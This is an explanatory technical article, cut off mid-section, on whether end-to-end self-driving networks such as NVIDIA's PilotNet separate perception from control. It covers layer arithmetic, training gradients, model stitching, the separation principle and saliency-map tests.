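# Perception and control inside end-to-end driving networks: why no fixed boundary separates them, and how to test, debug and verify such networks

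## The steering network and the claim made about it

Engineers have built self-driving software in two broad ways. A modular system divides the work among separate programs. One detects objects in the camera images and lists their positions, another predicts where those objects will go, a planner chooses the car's path, and a control program converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A person can read and check what each program passes on. An end-to-end system replaces this chain with a single neural network that takes in images and outputs either a steering command or a planned trajectory, which is a series of future positions for the car. Engineers train all the network's layers together on the error of that final output.

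*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 270 papers and describes the trade-off between modular and end-to-end systems. A modular system is easier to interpret and debug, but its parts have different goals. The detector is built to find objects accurately and the planner to drive safely and comfortably, so the detector can improve without the car driving any better. Errors also accumulate from one module to the next. End-to-end training optimizes the whole system for driving. Human-readable intermediate results then become optional, though a designer may keep some of them as extra outputs.

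The question of whether some layers of an end-to-end driving network still handle perception while others handle control goes back to a small network that the chip maker NVIDIA put into a car in 2016.

### From a camera image to a turning radius

In 1989, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a vehicle with a tiny neural network. A later project called DAVE drove a model car through junk-filled terrain, crashing about every 20 metres. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described a successor to both, DAVE-2, which NVIDIA soon renamed PilotNet.

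Software crops and shrinks each frame from the camera behind the windscreen to 200 by 66 pixels and splits it into three planes, one for brightness and two for colour, so 39,600 numbers enter the network. The first layer normalizes these numbers, rescaling them by a rule that the engineers set by hand and that training does not change.

Five convolutional layers follow. A convolution slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same at every position, the result is a map of where some local pattern occurs. The first three layers use 5 × 5 filters that move two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the height and width of the maps at each layer. The last two use 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. The fifth layer outputs 64 maps, each one row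 high and 18 columns wide.

The network then puts these numbers in a single list of 1,152 and passes it to three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before, whichever part of the image they came from. One last unit combines the ten into the output, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, or −0.02 if it goes left. The engineers used 1/*r* because *r* would be infinite on a straight road, where 1/*r* is 0.

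For training, the engineers recorded about 72 hours of human driving by late March 2016, mostly in central New Jersey. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane and sampled these at ten frames a second, with a larger share of curves so that the network would not favour driving straight. Good drivers seldom drift, and a network trained only on well-centred images has no examples of recovery. So the engineers added images shifted or rotated as if the car were off course, each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds.

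Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Here it is the mean squared difference between the network's command ŷ and the target command *y* over *N* images:

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

For each weight in the network, the gradient of the loss L gives the rate at which L would change if only that weight changed slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, and each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. The formula for L contains nothing about lane markings, other cars or the 1,152 numbers in the middle of the network, and nobody labelled road edges in the training data.

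### Counting the two sides

The engineers designed the convolutional layers to extract features, which means turning pixels into information about the scene, and the fully connected layers to act as a controller that turns this information into a steering command. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) lists the layer sizes for a close copy of NVIDIA's design, which is enough to calculate how much of the network lies in each part.

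| Layer | Output size | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 3 × 66 × 200 | 0 |
| Convolution 1 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
| Flattening | 1,152 | 0 |
| Fully connected 1 | 100 | 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | 50 | 5,050 |
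| Fully connected 3 | 10 | 510 |
| Output | 1 | 11 |

The convolutional layers have 131,348 parameters and the layers after them have 120,871. The total of 252,219 is close to the 250 thousand that NVIDIA stated. The network has 26.9 million connections, counting a weight each time the network uses it, which is also close to NVIDIA's figure of 27 million.

The diagram in the 2016 paper gives the flattened layer a width of 1,164, which is probably a mistake, since 64 × 18 is 1,152. The fisheye-camera network has an extra trained layer at this point that turns 1,152 numbers into 1,164, but such a layer would add about 1.34 million parameters and bring the total to about 1.6 million, more than six times NVIDIA's figure. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) describes a similar network of about 265,000 parameters in which flattening only reshapes the data and has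 no weights, which also fits NVIDIA's total. Using 1,164 instead of 1,152 would raise the later layers' parameter count only slightly, to about 122,000.

The intended split divides the parameters almost evenly, with 52 percent in the convolutional layers and 48 percent in the intended controller, but more than 99 percent of the connections are in the convolutional layers. Of the intended controller's 120,871 parameters, 115,300 are in the layer that reduces 1,152 numbers to 100.

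Working out where the middle of the lane lies is hard to classify as perception or control. Each of the 18 columns in the last convolution's output depends on a patch 61 pixels wide, in an image 200 pixels wide. The left and right edges of a nearby lane may well be further apart than that. If they are, the first layer that can compare them is the first layer of the "controller", even though the comparison sounds like perception.

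### How well it drove

Engineers can score a driving network with open-loop or closed-loop tests. In open-loop testing, they feed it recorded images and compare its outputs with what the human driver did. The outputs don't affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, the outputs move a real or simulated car, so a small error changes what the camera records next and can grow.

Open-loop tests are easy to run because they need only recordings, but a good score is weak evidence of good driving. Chen and colleagues point out that these tests cannot show whether a car recovers after it drifts, and that they count reasonable choices as errors. For example, if a driver could merge now or a moment later, the test accepts only the choice in the recording.

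NVIDIA's engineers tested in closed loop from the start. Their simulator played recorded video but warped each new frame to approximate the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car. The warping treats the ground as flat, so it distorts anything standing on it, such as poles and other cars. When the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The autonomy score counted each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90 percent. On real roads, the network steered for about 98 percent of a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, and it covered ten miles of a New Jersey highway without a human takeover.

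These scores measure the whole network. A drive that ends in a takeover counts as one failure, and the score doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the curve or detected it and steered badly.

### The two sentences

Bojarski and colleagues assign feature extraction to the convolutional layers and control to the fully connected layers. But they note that, with end-to-end training, it is "not possible to make a clean break" between the parts that work primarily as feature extractor and those that serve as controller. NVIDIA's blog version of the paper, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, repeats the remark. A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) described PilotNet in almost the same way in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, writing that there is "no hard boundary" between the two roles.

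Neither paper reports an experiment that looks for the boundary, such as comparing what different layers contain or training the two halves separately to see what changes. The engineers attributed the lack of a clear boundary to end-to-end training and stated it as an observation. They may well be right, but the claim rests on their authority as the system's builders rather than on measurements.

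The closest thing to evidence in the 2016 paper is a pair of pictures showing the activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input) of the first two convolutional layers. The outline of the road stands out in the activations for an unpaved road, while those for a forest with no road are mostly noise. This supports the claim that road features arise early without labels, but it doesn't show where control begins. The 2017 paper tests which regions of the image affect the steering, not what individual layers do.

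Both sentences also contain the word "primarily", which makes the claim milder than it first looks. They rule out a sharp line between perception and control, but still allow a gradual change in which early layers are mostly perception and late ones mostly control, with a mix of the two in between.

### The same question in newer systems

PilotNet soon stopped emitting a steering command. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. The path a car follows from a given steering angle also depends on the car and on the slope and surface of the road, and a single angle doesn't show where the car will go next. A steering angle is also awkward to combine with a separate obstacle detector. The later network emits a trajectory instead, which a control program outside the network follows. Its training target was 100 points, one metre apart, along a lane centre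 marked by human labellers. Early versions needed a takeover about every 10 km on the highway, but by mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 km between takeovers.

After this change, the term "controller" no longer refers to part of the network. The layers after feature extraction now act as a planner, so the question becomes where perception stops and planning starts.

In the 2020 design, the command for the manoeuvre (keep the lane, change left, take the exit) enters at the second fully connected layer, and no earlier layer receives it. The earlier layers must therefore compute the same thing whichever manoeuvre is commanded, so the choice among manoeuvres can take effect only from that point on. The later layers could still do a good deal of perception as well.

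Networks have since grown and diversified. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) sorts them by structure and by how they produce an action. Some still go straight from sensors to an action and have no perception labels. Planners with perception heads, such as UniAD and VAD, have additional outputs for tasks like mapping and tracking, and engineers train these outputs on separate labels alongside the trajectory. Trajectory scorers rate a set of candidate paths and choose the best, which keeps the output within what a car can physically do. Others start with random noise and refine it into a trajectory.

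Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on a language model that takes in images as well as text. Some output the trajectory as text or special tokens, and others pass the language model's internal state to a small attached network that produces the trajectory. In a dual-system VLA, the language model only supplies guidance, such as a written rationale, and a separate planner produces the trajectory.

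PilotNet, in 2016, received only the image, so its output depended entirely on the pixels. Many current models also receive the ego state, which includes the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle. These models can base part of their output on those readings without perceiving the road.

### Three questions in one

Hu and colleagues write the general form of a VLA as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where a backbone *F* processes the inputs *x* and a head *H* turns the result into an action *a*. In this notation, there is a clear boundary between *F* and *H*. Whether this answers NVIDIA's remark depends on what "boundary" means, because asking whether one exists combines three questions that have separate answers.

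One question is whether the design names two parts. This can be answered from the diagram, without an experiment, and the answer is partly convention. The supplement to *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) labels the modules of a steering network "Perception", "Measurement" and "Control". The perception module ends with two fully connected layers, whereas NVIDIA's engineers assigned all the fully connected layers in their network to the controller. The two networks are closely related, but their designers divided them differently.

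A separate question is whether scene information and driving decisions sit in different layers of the trained network. Only measurement can settle this, and the answer could vary with the network, the training data, and even the quantity being measured. For example, the curve of the road might be available in early layers and the gap to the next car in late ones. NVIDIA's two sentences are mostly about this question, since they describe how parts of the network *function*.

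For whoever has to sign off on a car, the most important question is whether an engineer can test or replace one part without the other. That requires more than the parts having different roles. Suppose measurements showed that PilotNet's convolutional layers did all the perceiving and its later layers did all the steering. To check the steering layers alone, a tester would still need to know which lists of 1,152 numbers represent a sharp left bend, and no document defines what those numbers mean. Replacement convolutional layers, even better ones, would most likely produce lists that the original later layers had never received in training.

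The 2020 network, by contrast, outputs a trajectory, a series of points in metres measured from the car, which a separate control program follows. An engineer can draw a trajectory by hand and check whether the control program follows it without running a camera or neural network. The engineer can also replace the control program without retraining anything.

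## Why joint training fixes no boundary

Bojarski and colleagues said their network has no clean break between perception and control because it was trained end to end, but they didn't explain why such training has that effect. Part of the explanation follows from the mathematics of training. The rest comes from experiments on image classifiers, a robot arm and simulated cars, and is less clear-cut.

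### The loss depends only on the output

Cutting a driving network at any layer splits it into a front part *h* and a back part *g*. For an image *x*, the front part computes a list of activations *z* = *h*(*x*), and the back part computes the driving output ŷ = *g*(*z*), so the whole network is *g*(*h*(*x*)). The weights in *h* are θ, and the weights in *g* are φ. For one image with target command *y*, the loss is L = (ŷ − *y*)².

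The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for each half:

∂L/∂φ = 2(ŷ − *y*) · ∂*g*/∂φ

∂L/∂θ = 2(ŷ − *y*) · ∂*g*/∂*z* · ∂*h*/∂θ

The gradient for θ is the product of the steering error, the sensitivity of the output to each activation at the cut, and the sensitivity of those activations to the weights in *h*. The middle factor, ∂*g*/∂*z*, depends on *g*, so the steering error changes *h* only through *g*. If the output of *g* does not depend on an activation, this factor is zero for that activation, and training does nothing to make it a better description of the road.

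Engineers can instead train a lane detector separately. They label the true lane position *z*\* in each image and use the loss (*z* − *z*\*)², whose gradient is 2(*z* − *z*\*) · ∂*h*/∂θ. The label gives *z* a meaning, and because the gradient doesn't contain the planner *g*, the detector learns the same thing whatever planner comes after it.

With joint training, the same two formulas hold whether the cut comes after PilotNet's second convolution, its fifth, or its first fully connected layer, so they don't identify a layer where perception ends. The updates to *h* also change as training goes on, because every step changes φ, which changes ∂*g*/∂*z* and therefore the direction in which the next step moves θ.

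This argument proves that *h* has no target of its own, but *h* may still do perception. If the right command depends on how the road bends, information about the bend has to pass through every layer of PilotNet, since no connection skips a layer. The road outlines in PilotNet's early activations, which appeared without any labels, fit this well. Some layer has to work out the bend, but the chain rule doesn't determine which one does or in what form the layers pass it on.

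### One function, many splits

Suppose that *A* is any invertible operation on the activations, meaning that another operation, *A*⁻¹, undoes it exactly. Put *A* at the end of the front half and *A*⁻¹ at the start of the back half. The two cancel:

*g*(*A*⁻¹(*A*(*h*(*x*)))) = *g*(*h*(*x*))

Both halves of the new network differ from the original's, but the network gives the same output for every possible image. If the original *h* produced two numbers, the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading, *A* could replace them with their sum and difference. The new *g* would recover the original numbers and steer exactly as before, but neither number at the cut would be the offset. Both networks have the same loss, so the loss does not favour the readable one.

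Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much of this freedom there is in the simplest case, a network of two linear layers. A linear layer only takes weighted sums, so *A* can be any invertible matrix. In one demonstration, a network learned to place items in a hierarchy of categories. The researchers then chose weights that solved the task perfectly, even though the hidden activations had almost nothing to do with it and formed the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

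The same analysis shows that there is less freedom among the solutions with the smallest weights. For these, the training data determine the hidden activations except for a rotation or reflection, so which inputs have similar activations is no longer arbitrary. Requiring resistance to noise in the weights has a similar effect, but requiring resistance to noise in the inputs or good performance on new data does not. Simulations by Braun and colleagues indicate that these findings carry over to non-linear networks. Engineers often penalize large weights during training, so a real network is probably closer to these constrained solutions than to an arbitrary one.

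Most convolutional networks put a further obstacle in the way of the argument. After each weighted sum they apply a simple non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If *A* replaced two activations with their sum and difference, the difference would often be negative, the ReLU would erase it, and *g* could not recover the original pair. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes that leave a network's output intact for every input. For ordinary layers of ReLU units, they list two:

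- reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights
- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) adds that some ReLU networks have further symmetries, but that there are networks of every size and shape that have only these two. Neither symmetry blends two features into one, so a unit that responds to the left road edge still does so after its position in the layer or its scale changes.

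So for a network like PilotNet, exact symmetry proves less than the formula with *A* suggests, but it does show that the numbers at a cut have no fixed units or order. A layer of 100 ReLU units, the width of PilotNet's first fully connected layer, can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways without changing how the car drives.

Driving models built on language models have more freedom to change their internal numbers without changing their output. They use transformers, which rely on attention to compare parts of the input by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. Zhao and colleagues show that an invertible matrix applied to the queries cancels out if the keys receive the matching inverse. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding position, such as rotary encodings, can limit this freedom.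 A transformer also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that every block reads and adds to. *ARO* (2026) reports that rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it can leave the output unchanged. The function the network computes therefore doesn't determine what any single number in the stream means.

### Moving work from one layer to another

Reordering and rescaling sound harmless, but a small example shows that even rescaling can turn a description of the road into a steering command.

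Imagine a camera with five pixels in a row. They look at points 1 m and 0.5 m to the left of the car, straight ahead, and 0.5 m and 1 m to the right. One lane mark is visible, and the pixel that sees it has the value 1 while the others are 0. The correct command is 1/*r* = −0.01 × offset, where the offset is the mark's position in metres, positive to the right. (In this example a negative command steers right, towards the mark, which reverses NVIDIA's convention.)

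One network computes the offset first. Its first layer multiplies the pixels by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. Its second layer multiplies that sum by −0.01. For a mark 1 m to the right, the first layer outputs 1 and the second outputs −0.01.

Another network weights the pixels by 0.01, 0.005, 0, −0.005 and −0.01. For the same mark, its first layer already gives −0.01, and its second layer multiplies that by 1. Both networks give the same command for every position of the mark, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

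The work can be done in the first layer, the second, or both. In the network that computes the offset, most people would call the first layer perception and the second control. In the direct network, the first layer seems to do everything. A third version could copy the five pixels through the first layer and do all the weighting in the second.

ReLU units don't prevent this. The offset-first network would need two of them, one for marks on the right and one for marks on the left, because a single unit would set negative offsets to zero. One permitted rescaling multiplies both units' incoming weights by 0.01 and divides their outgoing weights by 0.01, which changes the numbers in the middle from metres into sizes of steering command.

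The example also shows why parts of different networks don't fit together, even though each part works perfectly in its own network. If the front of the offset-first network is joined to the back of the direct one, a mark 1 m to the right produces a command of 1, a turn to the wrong side with a radius of 1 m. The opposite pairing produces a command of 0.0001, a turn to the wrong side with a radius of 10 km.

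An extra requirement can limit how training divides the work between layers. Suppose the command should be −0.01 × offset at low speed and −0.005 × offset at high speed, and the speed enters only at the second layer. The first layer then cannot compute the finished command and has to pass on the offset, in whatever units. In the 2020 version of PilotNet, the choice of manoeuvre enters late, so the layers before it cannot compute the finished command either. Training can divide the work in many more ways when a network receives only an image and does only one task.

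### Freezing the front and retraining the back

The arguments so far concern what training permits. They don't show whether trained layers depend on one another in ways that make a network perform worse when it is split between them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014).

They trained a network of eight layers on half of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each half had 500 categories and about 645,000 images, and the network named the right category for 62.5 percent of test images. They then copied the first *n* layers into a new network and froze them, so that further training couldn't change them. They gave the remaining layers random weights and trained these again on the same images. The original network's later layers already worked well with the frozen ones, so the researchers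 were testing whether training would find other later layers that worked as well.

With one or two frozen layers, the new network was as accurate as the original. With three to six it was less accurate, though the drop was largest with four or five and small with six. With seven, when there was little left to relearn, accuracy was also close to the original's. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers let the copied layers keep learning.

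Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had developed features that work only in combination, and the later layers couldn't relearn their part alone. One might also look for a boundary between perception and control in the middle of a driving network, but a classifier has no controller, so the result may not carry over. The result also depends on the training procedure as much as on the layers, since a better optimizer might have found the solution that retraining missed.

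The same study gives some support to a gradual change of roles. The researchers took layers from a network trained on one half of the categories, froze them, and reused them in a network trained on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. First layers trained on natural images nearly always contain detectors for edges and patches of colour, whatever the task. The third layer transferred slightly worse, and layers four to seven worse still. In layers six and seven, this was mainly because the features had become specific to the original categories.

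### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Engineers who want to replace a perception system need a different front half to work with the existing back half, so freezing the front half is not enough. Researchers study this compatibility with model stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, kept the joining layer very simple, so that it could translate between the two formats but add little computation of its own. In their convolutional networks, it formed weighted sums of the feature maps at each position separately. They report that networks with the same design but different random starting weights could be joined with up to 3 percent extra error. As a control, they joined an untrained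 front half to a trained back half, which worked badly, especially at late cuts. The joining layer therefore wasn't simply learning the task by itself. They point out that without a joining layer, even two networks that differ only in the order of their units would not fit together.

This result counts against the more extreme reading of the reparameterization argument. Training could in principle produce very different internal arrangements, but in these classifiers it produced ones that a simple translation could connect.

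Stitching is weaker evidence that two layers hold the same thing. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined the front part of one small image classifier to the back part of another. Accuracy could stay high even when the front part ended much later in its own network than the back part began in the other. The researchers suspect that the joining layer finds activations that lead to similar outputs but differ from those the back part normally receives. A successful join shows that the two parts can work together, but not that their networks divide the work in the same way.

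The depth of the cut matters too. In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020) trained networks to have interchangeable parts. Accuracy fell slightly as the cut moved later in the network, and considerably beyond a certain depth.

The experiment closest to driving is in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025). It used CarRacing, a simple game in which a network sees a track from above and chooses among five actions, such as steering left or braking. The researchers trained all of each network's layers together by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with points for progress. They called the convolutional layers the encoder and the layers after them the controller, the same split that NVIDIA's engineers intended.

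Researchers joined the encoder of one network to the controller of another that had learned the same task, with the same green background, from a different random start. The combined driver scored 175 points on average, with a standard deviation of 304. The researchers then used pairs of matching frames to fit an affine map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) from one encoder's activations to the other's. With this map in between, the score rose to 822, with a standard deviation of 62, close to the 829 that *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) reported for whole networks on the same track.

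The encoders had evidently learned much the same content in incompatible formats. The same translation worked less well in a spacecraft-landing game. It raised the average score from −413 to 19, while whole networks reached 221. The researchers suspect that landing is more sensitive to small mismatches.

Good translation also doesn't make the cut a natural boundary. In the 2024 work, the team placed it after the convolutions mainly because their method had to process each frame separately before combining them. Another cut might have worked as well. The affine map translates between two particular networks but doesn't define what any of the numbers mean, so a tester still couldn't check the controller alone. Feeding middle-layer activations from a driving VLA to its own unchanged planner avoids the second network, but it also leaves the meaning of the activations undefined.

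### Joint against separate training on a robot

If joint training makes a network hard to separate into perception and control, an engineer might prefer to train the two separately from the start. Levine, Finn and colleagues measured how much performance this loses on a real robot, a PR2 with a seven-jointed arm, in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015). The network took in a camera image and the arm's position and speed, and set the turning force at each joint 20 times a second. It learned to hang up a coat hanger, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle.

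The researchers compared joint training with two setups in which the vision layers first learned to locate the target object and then stayed fixed while the control layers learned the task. The control layers received only the object's estimated position in one setup, and the 32 image points used to estimate it in the other. The table gives success rates for target positions used in training.

| Task (trials) | Joint training | Separate, passing on image points | Separate, passing on estimated position |
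|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger (18) | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Shape-sorting cube (27) | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Toy hammer (45) | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Bottle cap (27) | 88.9% | 55.6% | not reported |

The arrangement that passes on an estimated position resembles a standard modular system, and it failed at almost every task except the coat hanger. Its position estimates were accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error. Passing on the image points worked much better, and joint training worked better still. At new target positions, joint training's lead over the image points was smaller, at 8 to 25 percentage points rather than 11 to 33.

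Joint training also led the vision layers to put more points on the objects that mattered for the task and fewer on the background. For the bottle, the jointly trained network marked both sides and the cap, while the network trained only to locate the bottle marked just its right edge. During joint training, the error in the arm's movements reached the vision layers through the chain rule and changed their features.

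Two details complicate this comparison. First, the jointly trained network also started from vision layers that had learned to locate the object, and the researchers trained its control layers alone for a while before training everything together. Without that stage, large early errors from the untrained control layers would have damaged the useful vision features. Second, the separate vision layers learned from only about 1,000 images, so a better position estimator might have closed some of the gap.

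### When splitting costs nothing

Control theory describes a case in which designing estimation and control separately loses nothing at all. Let *s* be the state of a system, such as a car's offset and heading, *u* the control command, and *o* the sensor reading. Suppose that each is a linear function of the others plus random noise:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *Ms*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *w*ₜ  and  *o*ₜ = *Cs*ₜ + *v*ₜ

*M*, *B* and *C* are known matrices, and the noise terms *w* and *v* follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The cost to minimize is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the deviation and the square of the control effort. Under these conditions, the separation principle holds, and the best command is *u* = −*K*ŝ, where ŝ is the best estimate of the state from all the readings so far. The matrix *K* is the one that would be best if the state were known exactly, so it doesn't depend on how noisy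 the sensors are. The Kalman filter, which computes ŝ, doesn't depend on the cost. The controller and the estimator can therefore be designed independently.

The quadratic cost explains much of this. Take a one-dimensional case where the aim is to make *s* + *u* as close to zero as possible. The expected cost is

E[(*s* + *u*)²] = (ŝ + *u*)² + Var(*s*)

The second term is the uncertainty about *s*. The choice of *u* can't change it, so the best command is *u* = −ŝ, however uncertain the estimate is.

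Keeping to the middle of a clear highway lane comes fairly close to these conditions because the deviations are small, but driving in general doesn't. Suppose a perception system is 90 percent sure that a pedestrian is standing 1.5 m to the side of the car's path and 10 percent sure that he is in it. His average position is 1.35 m to the side, and a planner that receives only this number would drive on. A careful driver would slow down because of the 10 percent chance that the pedestrian is in the path. The penalty for hitting someone isn't quadratic, so the uncertainty matters here as much as the estimate. Control also affects perception, because a driver can act to see better, for example by edging forward past a parked van.

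A separate planner would again lose nothing if the perception system passed on the probability of every possible scene, but no real system can do this for a busy street. It has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on what the planner will do. Levine and colleagues' robot had this problem on a small scale, because a single estimated position left out information the control layers needed.

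The separation principle is also about whether a designer can keep estimation and control apart, and it doesn't predict what joint training will produce. Even where the principle holds exactly, the middle layer of a jointly trained linear network could carry any invertible mixture of the components of the state estimate ŝ.

### Whether modules form unprompted

Separate roles might still emerge during training because they are an efficient way to solve a problem. One way to look for them is to freeze a trained network's weights and search for a mask that switches off every weight a given subtask doesn't need. The remaining weights are the part of the network that does that subtask. If the remaining weights for two subtasks overlap little, the network has developed separate parts for them.

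This method needs subtasks that a researcher can score separately. PilotNet outputs only a steering command, so a researcher cannot score its lane-finding alone. A planner that also outputs a map would be easier to test, but training on map labels would already have pushed some of its layers towards perception, so a separate part found there would not have formed on its own.

### What pushes layers towards roles

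A network's design limits how training can divide perception and control between layers. Convolution is the most important example. Because its weights are the same at every position, a convolutional layer can't treat a lane mark on the left differently from an identical one on the right. In the five-pixel example, a convolution could report where the mark is, but it couldn't apply the weights 0.01, 0.005, 0, −0.005 and −0.01, because these differ from pixel to pixel. That step needs a fully connected layer. PilotNet's convolutional layers therefore tend to detect features and its later layers tend to turn positions into steering, unless a mark's surroundings reveal its position. The architecture supports the intended split, but the later layers can still do perception too.

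A narrow layer also restricts the layers on both sides of it. The robot network reduces each of its last 32 feature maps to a single point in the image by turning the map into a set of probabilities that add up to 1 and taking the average position. The control layers get information from the camera only through these 32 pairs of coordinates. In a test of how well the vision layers located an object, this design had an average error of 1.30 cm, compared with 4.75 cm when an ordinary fully connected layer took its place. So a jointly trained network can have a dividing layer whose output a person can plot on the image, although training still determines what each point tracks. Some designers of driving networks build in such bottlenecks.

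A designer can also change the training. One option is to take a front half, or backbone, already trained on another task and freeze it, so that the steering error cannot change its weights θ. Another is to block the gradient at the cut. The network runs forward as usual, but the training software replaces the driving gradient with zero before it reaches *h*. The front half then needs its own loss, such as the error in detecting labelled lanes, which gives it the target that end-to-end training does not provide.

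Both methods make it clear what shaped the front half, but the back half still learns from the particular activations the front half produces, including their order, scale and mixture of features. An engineer who later swaps in a more accurate front half would have to retrain the back half or fit a translation from the new activations to the old ones.

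## Checking that the driving output depends on the image

Looking for a perception stage makes sense only if the driving output depends on the camera image. PilotNet's only input is the image, so its output must depend on it, and the remaining question is which parts of the image matter. A planner that also receives the ego state could produce plausible trajectories from the car's speed and recent motion alone. Its camera layers might then represent the road accurately without affecting where the car goes.

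A map of influential pixels is the weakest of the available checks, because making one doesn't involve changing the input. Tests that change the input and measure the output are stronger, especially when the output then drives a car.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or heat map, marks the pixels of an input image that seem to contribute most to the output. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, designed a method for making such maps as a debugging tool for steering networks, fast enough to run while the car drives. It reuses the activations that the convolutional layers have just computed. For PilotNet, the steps are:

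1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one. The 64 maps of the fifth convolution, each 1 × 18, become a single 1 × 18 map.
2. Enlarge that map to the size of the fourth convolution's maps, 3 × 20. Each number spreads evenly over the patch that its filter covered.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the fourth convolution's averaged map.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply again at each earlier layer, until the map is as large as the input image.
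5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

The early layers have sharp maps full of irrelevant detail. The late layers have discarded most of that detail, but their maps are coarse. Multiplying the two sets of maps keeps the sharp detail only where the late layers are also active.

Bojarski and colleagues proved that, for a pixel *p* with value *v*(*p*), the method computes

score(*p*) = *c* · *v*(*p*) · Σ (product of the activations along a path)

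where *c* is a constant and the sum runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces the output back through the network. The researchers judged the two sets of maps very similar by eye, and noted that no standard measure of a map's quality existed.

Most of the maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings and left out horizontal lines on the road, which don't matter for steering. One map, though, highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings.

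The formula's paths end at the last convolution, so the map doesn't depend on PilotNet's fully connected layers. If the first of those layers multiplied a strong activation by zero, the map could still highlight the pixels behind it, even though they didn't affect the steering. Replacing the weights in all the fully connected layers with random ones would leave the map unchanged. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes VisualBackProp as a heuristic, which seems right. It finds pixels that strongly activate the convolutional layers, but a separate test is needed to check whether those pixels also affect the steering.

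### Moving the highlighted regions

Bojarski and colleagues ran such a test on PilotNet in their 2017 paper. They selected all pixels with saliency scores above a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels, an amount they chose by trial. They then shifted either these regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in the steering command, 1/*r*, over 200 images.

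Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image did. Moving the background had a much smaller effect. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't list the values, so this comparison is only approximate.

This is much better evidence than the map alone, because the steering changed when the researchers changed the pixels. The 30-pixel margin weakens it somewhat. If the margin extends in every direction, a single highlighted pixel becomes a 61-by-61 patch in an image of only 200 by 66 pixels. The highlighted regions could then cover most of the road, and almost any method that picked out the road would pass the test. Moving a region of the same size chosen without the map would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one.

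Even a perfect map would not show what any layer represents. Suppose the map highlights the base of a parked car. A middle layer might hold the distance to the car, the position of the road's edge, or a finished command to steer slightly left, and the map could look the same in all three cases. The first layer outputs an offset in one of the five-pixel networks described earlier and a steering command in the other. Both networks give the same output for every image, so any map based on how the output responds to each pixel must be identical for both.

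### Removing or degrading the image

A blunter test is to remove the image and measure how much worse the network drives. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to Impromptu-VLA, a driving VLA with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt containing the ego state and three seconds of history.

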